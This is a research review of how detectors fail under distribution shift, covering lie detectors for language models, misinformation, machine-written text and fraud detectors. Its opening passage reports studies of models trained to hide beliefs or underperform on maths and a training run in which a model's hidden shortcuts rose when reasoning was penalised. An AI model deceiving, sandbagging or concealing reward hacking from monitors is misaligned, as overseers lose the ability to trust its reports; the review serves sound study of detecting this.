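Most of these experiments used prompts to make a model lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also tested models that had learned to lie in training. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman or a habit of underperforming on maths questions. To reduce the risk that a model was only repeating a learned phrase, they kept training examples in which its written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They argue that earlier models of this type often gave little sign of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

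The table shows median results. Guessing would give 0.50 on either measure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

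The two probes' AUCs fell less than their accuracies, so part of their loss came from thresholds that no longer suited the new cases. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the only cause of their failures. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training had made these lies harder for it to detect.

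Detectors generally did better on prompted lies from more capable models, across 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether the same holds for lies that come from training.

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the tested model's belief. Training pressure can also change which failures are visible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised signs of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts taken silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anthropic already runs monitors based on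 translating a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

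## What has misinformation detection shown?

Detectors of false news often score above 99% on the dataset that supplied their training articles, then do much worse on other topics or publishers. They mostly learn features that accompany false stories in one dataset, such as a website's house style, and those features often don't carry over to other datasets. A shortage of examples is not the main cause, because researchers in this field usually have hundreds or thousands of labelled false stories.

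### Texts, sources and spread

According to *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025), detectors typically rely on a story's content, how it spreads or the credibility of the users involved. A detector that uses only the text can score a story as soon as it appears, while one that uses reposts and replies needs the story to spread first. None of this evidence establishes whether a claim is true. A false claim can be as well written as a true one, and rejecting it then requires outside knowledge.

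A detector can score well by learning a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether a story is true. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test articles, so the same publishers, topics and events appear in both parts. Suppose all the false stories in a dataset come from websites that caption their pictures "featured image". A detector that looks only for that caption will do as well on the test as in training, but will miss false stories from other websites.

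Many misinformation datasets contain superficial cues that predict the label. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) flags six datasets of short claims and six of longer texts in which certain words predict the label unrealistically well. In popular rumour datasets, researchers collected posts by keyword and labelled whole events at once, so the words that name an event can give away the label. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) found a post that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph but was labelled false because it matched the keywords of a false story about Malaysia Airlines. The survey *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023) cites a performance loss of around 30% when a detector moves from one news domain to another.

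### An audit of a widely used dataset

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular dataset of 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so no publisher appears in both classes. The word "(Reuters)" appears in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. A detector given only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews", classified every article correctly. In a random split, 19% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles.

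Verma measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Removing the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a logistic regression only from 0.994 to 0.981. The remaining signal was spread throughout the writing style. Training on 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933, and deleting the 1,000 most predictive words still left an F1 of 0.926. The word "said" and the names of weekdays suggested a real article, while "video" and "featured image" suggested a fake one.

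Verma then tested detectors on topics absent from their training data and, separately, on articles published after the training articles. The best linear model is the one that scored highest on validation data. DistilBERT is a small language model that Verma fine-tuned on the same articles.

| Detector | Test split | Share fake | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
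| Best linear model | Random | 46% | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Best linear model | Later dates | 11% | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| Best linear model | New topics | 12% | 0.701 | 0.950 | 0.807 | 0.889 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 46% | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Logistic regression | New topics | 12% | 0.560 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.837 |
| DistilBERT | New topics | 12% | 0.149 | 0.999 | 0.259 | 0.802 |

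On new topics, the best linear model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, and logistic regression's fell from 0.98 to 0.70. But fake articles were also much rarer in that test, which lowers precision even if the detector is as good as before. To separate the two effects, Verma randomly discarded real articles until fakes again made up 46% of the test. The best model's F1 rose to 0.94, and Verma concluded that most of the fall came from the lower base rate and a threshold that no longer suited it.

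The effects of rarer fakes and new topics are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. The model's false positive rate rose from about 0.6% to 5.5% on the new topics. Rarer fakes alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.97, and the extra errors alone to about 0.94. Together they lowered it to 0.81, because false alarms increased while true alarms became much rarer.

Verma measures the loss of ranking ability by average precision, which fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 on new topics. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, but it does depend on the share of fakes in the test. The test on later dates is a fairer comparison because its share of fakes was nearly the same as in the new-topic test. Average precision on later dates was 0.996, so the model did rank articles less well on new topics. With the best threshold for each test, its F1 was 0.98 on later dates and 0.89 on new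 topics. Worse ranking therefore explains about half of the gap between these two tests, and a poor threshold explains the rest. A developer would need labelled articles on the new topics to fix the threshold.

DistilBERT had the highest F1 on the random split, 0.999, and by far the lowest on new topics, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles. Its validation F1 was 0.9995 because the validation articles came from the same topics as the training articles. A developer choosing between the models by validation F1 would therefore have picked the one that did worst on new topics. Five separate runs gave similar results. A more capable model may learn a shortcut more precisely if the training data has no examples where the shortcut fails.

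None of the models transferred to LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement true. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the drop reflects differences in both length and source. The test on new topics also changed more than the topic, because the subject labels partly reflect which section or outlet an article came from.

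### Why a split by date can look harmless

In Verma's test on later articles, the best model's F1 was 0.991 once fakes again made up 46% of the articles, as good as on the random split. But the same publishers appear before and after the cut-off date, and their house styles hardly changed during 2016 and 2017. The detector was recognising the websites, so the false stories could have changed completely without lowering the score much. A high score on later articles therefore doesn't show that the writers of false stories kept the same tactics.

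Splitting the data by date made a much larger difference in other data. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) trained detectors on older social media posts from four rumour datasets and tested them on the newest ones. They averaged F1 over rumours and other posts. On Twitter15, the language model BERT's F1 fell from 0.88 with random splits to 0.53 with splits by date. It fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on PHEME, which covers breaking news, but only from 0.91 to 0.88 on Weibo, a Chinese dataset.

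Rumours about an event tend to appear within a short time, so a random split puts near-copies of the same post in both training and test data. On Twitter15, 23% of test posts closely matched a training post under the random split, compared with 2% under the split by date. BERT classified all the near-copies in the random split correctly. But it also classified 89% of the other test posts correctly, compared with 57% of all test posts in the split by date. Most of the gap must therefore have a cause other than near-copies, probably that the other posts in the random split still covered events from the training data.

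A split by date is a hard test only if the features a detector relies on change over time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the related point that researchers can't study change in security data with a dataset collected at a single moment, however they split it.

### Reversing the shortcuts

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how strongly detectors rely on particular shortcuts. They first used existing differences between texts, such as a positive or negative tone. They trained detectors on false stories with a negative tone and true stories with a positive one, then tested them on the opposite pairing. A detector that learned only the tone would get every test case wrong, so accuracy far below 50% is a sign that it relied on the shortcut.

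The effect varied widely between datasets. When Wan and colleagues reversed the tone on PHEME, the accuracy of DeBERTa, another language model, fell from 90% to 31%. On some other datasets, reversing a feature made no difference or even raised accuracy. Judging by the percentages, some of these tests seem to have contained only a few dozen texts, so the individual results are uncertain.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues used a language model to add the shortcuts. The model rewrote each text in two opposite ways, for example with simple or complex words, while keeping its meaning. They again paired each version with one label in training and the other label in the test. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets, which was 80.2% without added shortcuts.

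| Feature added | Accuracy with the pairing reversed | Accuracy after the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| General rewriting by a language model | 11.2% | 36.2% |
| Positive or negative tone | 19.2% | 45.4% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 52.5% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Young or old author | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Male or female author | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The imagined authors' age and gender had little effect, probably because the rewriting hardly conveyed them. Human judges couldn't tell which version was supposed to come from which author. Three detectors designed to resist shortcuts also fell to between 7% and 23% on the first four features. Two language models that judged the texts without training on them lost at most about six percentage points, but they started at only 54% and 59% accuracy.

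The remedy also uses a language model, which rewrites every text before the detector trains on it or scores it. Wan and colleagues tried paraphrasing the texts, summarising their factual content and making their emotional tone neutral. They report relative improvements of up to 838%, but that figure is for a detector that went from 6.8% to 63.9%. The best remedy left DeBERTa's accuracy close to or below chance, and slightly reduced its accuracy when there was no strong shortcut to remove. Combining two remedies worked better on a dataset of posts about vaccines, the only dataset for which they report testing a combination.

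Completely reversing a shortcut is a harsher test than most detectors will meet in use. It measures how much they depend on the shortcut, and their accuracy in use would depend on how well the shortcut still worked. But removing shortcuts doesn't give a detector the knowledge it needs. Wan and colleagues also built two datasets of plain factual statements, where the false ones give wrong answers, such as Thessaloniki as the capital of Greece. Trained detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these.

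### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have similar problems, although such text can be true. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on each of four benchmarks and tested it on all four. It matched or beat most of the specialised detectors designed for these benchmarks. The table shows the share of machine-written texts it caught at a 1% false positive rate, with results on the benchmark used for fine-tuning in bold.

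| Training benchmark | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | **99.9%** | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE (ten kinds of text) | 52.9% | **80.1%** | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic writing) | 83.2% | 3.5% | **92.4%** | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE (five kinds of text) | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | **78.4%** |

A detector trained on MIRAGE transferred unevenly, catching 89% of the machine-written peer reviews but only 4% of the machine-written texts in FAID. Its high AUC on FAID (0.92) did not reflect this low recall.

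Training on several benchmarks together did not always beat training on a single source. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks at a time and tested them on the fourth. The best pooled detectors had AUCs of 0.997 on IntelLabs, 0.610 on MAGE, 0.828 on FAID and 0.868 on MIRAGE. The best single-source detectors did better on MAGE (0.725) and FAID (0.920), though nobody could have known in advance which source to choose. The best one on MAGE was an older OpenAI detector, which may have had an advantage because some MAGE texts came from similarly old language models.

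Changing only the kind of writing also caused errors. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth. Over all ten tests, the detectors gave 60% of the human-written texts at least a 95% chance of being machine-written. Resetting the threshold for each new kind of text lowered the false positive rate to 1%, but the detectors then caught only 59% of the machine-written texts on average.

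Giving the detector ten labelled examples of each class from the new kind of text raised recall to 62.5%. Averaging the adapted detector's scores with the original's, with more weight on the original when it was more confident, raised recall to 69%. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose this averaging method after comparing several on the same tests. Still, a few examples of a new kind of text helped, as they did for the jailbreak detector that Peng and colleagues retrained after seeing one attack.

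### Rewriting that hides lies

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and a language model could rewrite statements to fool a trained deception classifier. The model made lies pass as truths in 90.6% of cases, but made truths pass as lies in only 4.2%. People succeeded in 52.7% and 52.2% of cases, respectively.

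The language model seems to have made general changes that the classifier associated with truth, whichever kind of statement it was rewriting. If people who want to deceive routinely polish their writing with language models, a detector like this could lose most of its recall without raising more false alarms. Its operators might not notice the loss, since they see the false alarms but not the missed lies.

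### Training on restyled articles

One defence is to train on articles in several styles, so that style no longer predicts the label. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational one. They kept the original label for both versions. The detector, which they call SheepDog, then learns from a loss with three parts:

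loss = error on the original article + disagreement between the original and its rewrites + error in explaining why a story is fake

The second part penalises the detector if its prediction changes with the style. A real story in a sensational tone is much like a hard negative, while a fake story in a sober tone is an example of a failure that is easy to miss. For the third part, GPT-3.5 supplied reasons why each fake article was fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

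For the main test, GPT-3.5 rewrote real articles in the style of a tabloid and fake ones in the style of CNN. The table compares SheepDog with RoBERTa, the language model SheepDog builds on, using F1 averaged over real and fake articles.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, restyled test | SheepDog, restyled test | RoBERTa, original test | SheepDog, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
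| GossipCop (celebrities) | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.741 | 0.758 |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes and propaganda) | 0.525 | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.930 |

Nearly all of the gain on restyled articles came from training on rewritten articles. Without them, SheepDog scored 0.767, 0.710 and 0.533, hardly better than RoBERTa. Training on restyled articles didn't reduce performance on the originals, unlike training only on successful attacks in the question-answering experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues rewrote every article and also kept the original.

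The improvement on LUN's original articles would be the best evidence of transfer, since nobody had restyled them. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the test articles coming from publishers absent from the training data, but they also say they split this dataset at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both parts. The gains on restyled articles could also be smaller in practice, because GPT-3.5 rewrote both the training and the test articles. The approach covers only changes of style, so detecting a fake story about a new subject, with new kinds of false evidence, would need a different approach.

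### Domain-adversarial training

Another method, domain-adversarial training, is meant to remove information about the topic or source without rewriting anything. It trains two parts of the same program with opposing goals. This is a third use of the word "adversarial", since it involves neither changing the inputs nor searching for the detector's mistakes.

The program has an encoder, which turns each story into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that read those numbers. One predicts whether the story is false and the other predicts its domain, such as its topic or the dataset it came from. The domain classifier learns to do this as well as it can. The encoder learns to help the first classifier and hinder the second, by minimising

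error in judging truth − λ × error in predicting the domain

where λ sets how strongly training penalises features that reveal the domain. Engineers usually implement this with a gradient-reversal layer, which *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) describes for posts about disasters. The layer passes the numbers on unchanged, but when the domain classifier sends back a correction, the layer multiplies it by −λ before it reaches the encoder. A change that would have made the domain easier to predict therefore makes it harder.

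This can only work if both true and false stories occur in each domain. In the dataset that Verma audited, the publisher determines the label, so an encoder that removed all trace of the publisher would also remove everything that separates the two classes. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (2025) describes later methods that try to correct two weaknesses. One is class confusion, in which making the domains look alike also blurs the difference between true and false stories. The other is negative transfer, in which learning from one domain makes the detector worse on another.

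Researchers have used gradient reversal since 2020 to adapt fake news detectors from one dataset to another, according to *Emotion-guided Cross-domain Fake News Detection using Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2022). How much it helps is less clear. In *MOMENTA*, Abdollahinejad, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) combined it with many other methods in a detector that uses both text and images. On four datasets, their detector was 0.26 to 1.70 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier ones. But they measured these gains on each dataset's own test articles, and they didn't test the detector without its domain-adversarial part. They acknowledge that it still needs tests on data unlike its training data.

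Other information may matter more for transfer. *Domain Adaptive Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that adversarial training worked well across domains, but that performance fell severely without users' comments and their interactions with the news. The best transfer result is from *E-CaTCH* (2025), whose detector groups posts by event and tracks how their text and images change over time. It was 88% to 90% accurate on datasets it hadn't trained on. After training on posts about COVID-19, it was 89.1% accurate on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, compared with the 95.5% that Abdollahinejad and colleagues give for it on Fakeddit's own test. That loss is much smaller than in Verma's test on LIAR, though a detector can also transfer well because two datasets share the same shortcuts.

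### Rare false stories

Most of these datasets contain similar numbers of true and false cases. Fakes make up 46% of the articles that Verma kept after removing duplicates and exactly half of the three datasets that Wu and colleagues used. Deceptive statements make up 52% of those used to test Pfründer and colleagues' classifier. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* lists such unrealistic proportions among the biases that invalidate many published detection results.

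The experiments are therefore better tests of new tactics than of rarity. Verma's best linear model had a precision of 99% on the random split and 70% on new topics. If only one article in 1,000 were fake, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 15% on the random split and less than 2% on new topics.

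## What has fraud detection shown?

Fraud detectors partly determine their own training data, because a bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent mainly when someone investigates it or a customer complains. Some detectors stopped finding new frauds within weeks of an outside event, while another showed no measurable loss of performance over time.

### From alert to retraining

A bank that uses a fraud detector typically repeats five steps:

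1. The detector scores each payment as it arrives.
2. It raises alerts for the highest-scoring payments.
3. Investigators check as many alerts as they have time for, and label each as fraud or ordinary.
4. Over the following weeks, customers dispute other payments, which reveals some of the frauds that the detector missed.
5. The bank retrains the detector on both sets of labels, and treats old payments that nobody disputed as ordinary.

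Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) described this cycle in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* and studied it using more than 75 million card payments made over three years. Much of the earlier research had assumed that the bank soon learns whether each payment was fraudulent.

Because customers take time to report fraud, a bank has to choose between recent data and complete labels. Suppose that half of the frauds that investigators miss come to light within two weeks, half of the rest in the next two weeks, and so on. If the bank retrains on the past week's payments, only about 15% of those missed frauds will have the right label, and the detector will learn to treat the other 85% as ordinary payments. If the bank uses only payments that are at least eight weeks old, at least 94% will have the right label, but the training data will have no examples of a scam that began last month.

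The other distortion comes from what the bank inspects. The propensity score e(x), a fraud's chance of getting a label, is here roughly

e(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x)) × c(x)

where a(x) is the chance that investigators check it and c(x) is the chance that a customer reports it if they don't. A fraud that scores low and that the victim overlooks, such as a charge of less than a dollar, has a low chance of both. The bank then trains on it as an ordinary payment, and oversampling the known frauds doesn't correct this.

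Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one detector on investigators' recent labels and another on the older, delayed labels, then averaged the two scores. This put more frauds among the top alerts than training a single detector on all the labels. Investigators label very few payments, so the delayed labels far outnumber theirs in a pooled training set. But the investigators' labels are the most recent, and they include the false alarms that the detector most needs to learn from.

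### Which cases to inspect

Investigators usually check the cases with the highest scores. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, used simulated insurance claims to show how this can stop a detector from learning. Each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and its probability of fraud was

σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Both weights were really 1, but the simulated insurer initially believed that they were about 2 and 1. It inspected one claim at a time, 1,000 in all, and updated its estimates after each.

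An insurer that always picked the most suspicious claim inspected only claims with both features equal to 1. The probability of fraud for such a claim depends on the sum of the two features' weights, so the insurer learned that the weights add up to 2 but not how to divide the total between them. Given its initial beliefs, its estimates should settle near 1.5 and 0.5, and more inspections of the same kind would never correct them. It would then give a claim with only the first feature an 82% chance of fraud and a claim with only the second 62%, when the true figure for both is 73%.

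Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. In the simulation, this led to the correct weights. They conjecture that a strategy will work if the inspected claims vary enough in their features, but they haven't proved it. They did prove that the insurer can update its model as if it had picked claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on what it has already observed. The insurer in the example therefore updated its model correctly but failed because the claims it inspected varied too little. The proof covers only inspected claims, so it doesn't apply to a bank that labels all its unchecked payments as ordinary.

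Fraud was common in this simulation, since every claim had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent. A second simulation included claims with a chance as low as 0.25%, and picking claims at random, weighted by score, again led to the right answer. But the model had the correct formula and only one unknown weight, so it could learn about low-risk claims from inspections of high-risk ones. Thompson sampling, a standard alternative, split the claims into 50 groups and estimated each one separately. It rarely selected claims from the low-risk groups, so it learned little about them. A bank facing an entirely new type of fraud is closer to the Thompson sampling case, because it has no formula connecting the new type to the old ones.

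Random checks also find very little when fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and can check 100. Its top 100 alerts contain 40 frauds, which leaves 60 among the other 99,900 payments. If it switches ten checks a day from alerts to payments picked at random from the rest, it misses up to four more frauds a day and finds one that the alerts missed about every five and a half months. Using those ten checks on kinds of payment that investigators have neglected, such as those to a new type of merchant, would find more if the missed frauds are concentrated there.

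### Bitcoin transactions under a strict time split

The best-known public test of detectors over time uses the Elliptic dataset of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions. The dataset labels 46,564 of them as either illicit (sent by a scam or ransomware group, for example) or licit (sent by an exchange, for example). The transactions come from 49 short periods about two weeks apart. Researchers usually train on the first 34 periods and test on the last 15.

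Many fraud detection studies have used graph neural networks, which score a transaction partly by looking at the transactions connected to it. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) retested this approach without letting any network see data from the test periods during training. The best graph network, GraphSAGE, had an F1 of 0.689. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.821 using only each transaction's listed features. The forest also beat the published scores of earlier graph networks, which Maganti lists as 0.70 to 0.77 but didn't rerun under the stricter rules.

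The random forest had already beaten graph networks in the paper that introduced the dataset, *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019). It had an F1 of 0.788, compared with 0.720 for the best graph network. Maganti presents the forest's win as a reversal of the consensus, and gives the 2019 forest's score as 0.64.

The forest's score probably overstates how well it would catch new criminals. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out what most of the dataset's unnamed features mean. Many describe the Bitcoin addresses in a transaction, for example by giving the total amount an address has ever received. Elliptic calculated these figures once, after the test period ended, and used the same values for every transaction involving that address. The features therefore contain information from the future, and they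 can also identify the address. Since a transaction gets its label from the sender's address, a detector can recognise an illicit address it saw in training without learning what illicit transactions look like.

Maganti's precautions don't remove this problem, because the forest uses the same features. The "local" features account for 82% of its decisions by a standard measure of importance, but according to Šafář and colleagues, only 21 of the 94 describe only the transaction itself.

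In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) removed both kinds of leak from a related dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions. It has 265,352 labelled addresses, 5.4% of them illicit, and each appears only once. The original split ignored dates, so addresses from the same weeks landed in both training and test data. Liang and colleagues split the addresses by when they first appeared, then recalculated the features of training addresses using only transactions before the cut-off.

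| Test | Random forest F1 | Comparison F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions, later periods (Weber and colleagues) | 0.788 | 0.720 (best graph network) |
| Transactions, later periods (Maganti) | 0.821 | 0.689 (best graph network) |
| Addresses, mixed dates (Liang and colleagues) | 0.846 | 0.110 (logistic regression) |
| Addresses, later dates | 0.257 | 0.288 (logistic regression) |
| Addresses, later dates, features without future data | 0.291 | 0.285 (logistic regression) |

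Under the time split, the forest lost more than two thirds of its F1 score and its whole advantage over logistic regression. A change in the base rate can't explain the drop, because illicit addresses made up 5.4% of the training data and 5.3% of the test data. Cleaning the features made little difference, since it changed them for only 1.45% of training addresses. But Liang and colleagues measured F1 only at a threshold of 50%, which may have been a poor choice and may account for part of the loss. For comparison, flagging every address would have given an F1 of 0.10.

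### What happened after a dark market closed

Even on the transaction data, an average over the whole test hides a sudden failure. A dark market, a website for illegal trade, closed at period 43, and every method Weber and colleagues tested did poorly afterwards. They also retrained a random forest after every period, assuming the true labels were available immediately, but it still couldn't reliably detect the new illicit transactions. A bank that waits weeks for its labels would do worse.

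Maganti found the same collapse in all his models. The illicit transactions must have changed in ways that made them harder to detect, although he argues that they looked much the same as before. He attributes the collapse to a fall in their share of transactions, from 11.1% in period 42 to 1.8% in period 43. A smaller share alone would have left recall unchanged, but the recall of one version of GraphSAGE fell from 36% to 6% between those two periods. By period 49 the illicit share was back at 11.8%, about the same as in training, yet recall was only 4%.

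Maganti supports his explanation with a test showing that transactions as a whole stayed similar. But most transactions are licit, so such a test can easily miss a change in the illicit ones. He also links the fall to events in early 2019, but the data end in October 2017.

### Phishing from 2016 to 2024

Phishing messages try to trick people into giving away private information such as passwords, often through a link to a fake website. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, tested detectors that judge these links by features like length, characters and redirections. They took about 10,000 links from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. The table shows the recall of a random forest, with its false positive rate in brackets. Where the training and test years match, the figures come from cross-validation, which tests each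 forest on links it didn't train on.

| Training year | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% (10.8%) | 56.2% (21.4%) | 65.9% (33.4%) | 56.9% (19.3%) |
| 2019 | | 83.1% (14.2%) | 75.9% (21.5%) | 68.1% (19.7%) |
| 2021 | | | 78.4% (16.9%) | 68.9% (19.7%) |

The forest trained on 2016 data missed about 44% of phishing links from 2019, compared with 17% for a forest trained on 2019 links. It also raised more false alarms. More recent training data helped, as one would expect if phishing changes gradually.

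However, each year's links came from a separate dataset, so the table mixes the effect of time with differences in how people collected the links. The losses don't grow steadily as the gap in years widens, since the forest trained on 2016 links had almost the same recall on 2024 links as on 2019 ones. Fernando and Komninos also used three other datasets, each covering one to three years. Within each, they trained on earlier links and tested on later ones, and the forest's recall was 94% to 97%. Those tests covered shorter periods, but they suggest that some of the losses in the table come from changing datasets.

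As a remedy, the study also tested a program that compares each link with known phishing and known harmless links, and overrules the forest if the link is closer to the other class. For the forest trained on 2016 data, this raised recall on 2019 links from 56.2% to 74.3% and cut the false positive rate from 21.4% to 9.1%. The program used a separate calibration set to choose its limits, so it had data that the forest alone did not.

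### A study that found no significant drop

Ozechi (2026) reached a different result in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using the IEEE-CIS dataset of card and online payments. He trained a random forest on the earliest 60% of the payments and tested it on four later windows of 59,054 payments each. Fraud made up 3.1% to 4.3% of each window.

In each window, between 54% and 70% of the payments' features had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. But the forest's AUC didn't fall significantly in any window, and it rose slightly in three. In a further test, knowing which payments were fraudulent didn't help a program tell old payments from new ones, so Ozechi found no sign that the relationship between features and fraud had changed.

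This doesn't rule out a new type of fraud. If 5% of the frauds in a window were of a new type, and the AUC on those frauds fell from 0.90 to 0.50, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.02. The overall AUC already moved by up to 0.027 between the training period and the later windows, so a fall of 0.02 would be hard to notice. A bank would need to measure recall separately for each type of fraud, and it can't do that for a type it hasn't identified.

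### What decides whether fraud drifts

The Bitcoin and card-payment results are compatible because a detector relies on the differences between frauds and ordinary payments, not on how payments look overall. If prices rise and people shop on new devices, most features change, but stolen cards may still stand out in the same way. When a market closes, its sellers' transactions disappear, and the remaining illicit transactions come from people with different habits. Drift therefore depends heavily on how quickly one group of fraudsters replaces another.

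How quickly a detector ages also depends on what it has learned. Criminals can easily replace an address or change the exact form of a link, so a detector that relies on such details will age quickly. They can't so easily avoid moving money out of an account, so features that describe this should last longer. The Bitcoin address data fit this explanation, since the forest did very well when the test included addresses from the same weeks as the training data and poorly when all the addresses were new. But no experiment here varied the features while keeping the frauds the same.

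### Finding new types of fraud

Supervised detectors, which train on labelled frauds, usually do better than unsupervised ones on standard tests. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a comparison on the Elliptic data in which all seven unsupervised methods did substantially worse than a random forest. The comparison favours the random forest because only a detector trained on labels can benefit from recognising an address it has seen before. It also measures performance on all illicit transactions together, not on new types separately.

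Unsupervised detectors can drift as well. Ozechi tested an isolation forest, which gives high scores to payments that a few random splits of the data separate from the rest. Its F1 fell steadily from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Changes in the fraud rate don't fully explain the decline, because fraud was more common in the last window than in the second. Retraining on later payments raised F1 by 6% to 10% but didn't stop the decline. This kind of detector may do worse when ordinary customers change their habits, even if the supervised detector is unaffected.

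The best evidence that an unsupervised search can find new fraud comes from a financial institution that already had a working classifier. In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) looked for cards that behaved as if a program controlled them. They summarised each card with four numbers: its transaction count, the number of different time gaps between transactions, the number of different amounts paid, and the median amount. They plotted pairs of these numbers for all cards, and a person circled the groups of points that lay away from the rest.

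A card with 100 transactions, each exactly five seconds after the last, has only one distinct time gap and stands out immediately. The search found three patterns that the institution's experts hadn't known about:

| Name | Regular timing | Repeated amounts | Small amounts | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Machine-gun | Yes | Yes | Not required | Fraudulent or highly suspicious |
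| Penny Hunter | Yes | Not required | Yes | Fraudulent or highly suspicious |
| Bursty Poster | Yes | No | No | Not confirmed |

One card had been used for 66 transactions, mostly for $0.99 with the same small merchant and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered them legitimate, but its staff confirmed fraud after receiving the alert and reviewing the case. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the search caught hundreds of fraudulent transactions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

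"New" here means new to the institution's experts, who also decided what counted as confirmed. The paper's account of the method doesn't give the share of circled cards that turned out to be honest, so the precision is unclear. The search also relied on fraudsters automating and repeating their actions, so it would miss a scam in which each victim makes one large payment. Its advantage over random inspection is that an investigator can judge a whole group of similar cards by looking at a few.

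### Anticipating the fraudster's response

Fraudsters can also change their behaviour because of the detector. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. The fraudster can change a fraud with features x into one with features x′, but every change has a cost. A spammer who replaces a word that filters recognise may make the message less persuasive, and a thief who takes less money at a time earns less. The fraudster makes the cheapest change that gets past the detector, if

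gain from getting through − cost of changing x to x′ > gain from leaving x unchanged

The detector's designer can work out these changes in advance. If a(x) is the form that a fraud x takes after the fraudster's best response, then

P(x′ | fraud, after the response) = sum of P(x | fraud) over every x with a(x) = x′

The designer then trains the detector to expect this new distribution instead of the one in the past data.

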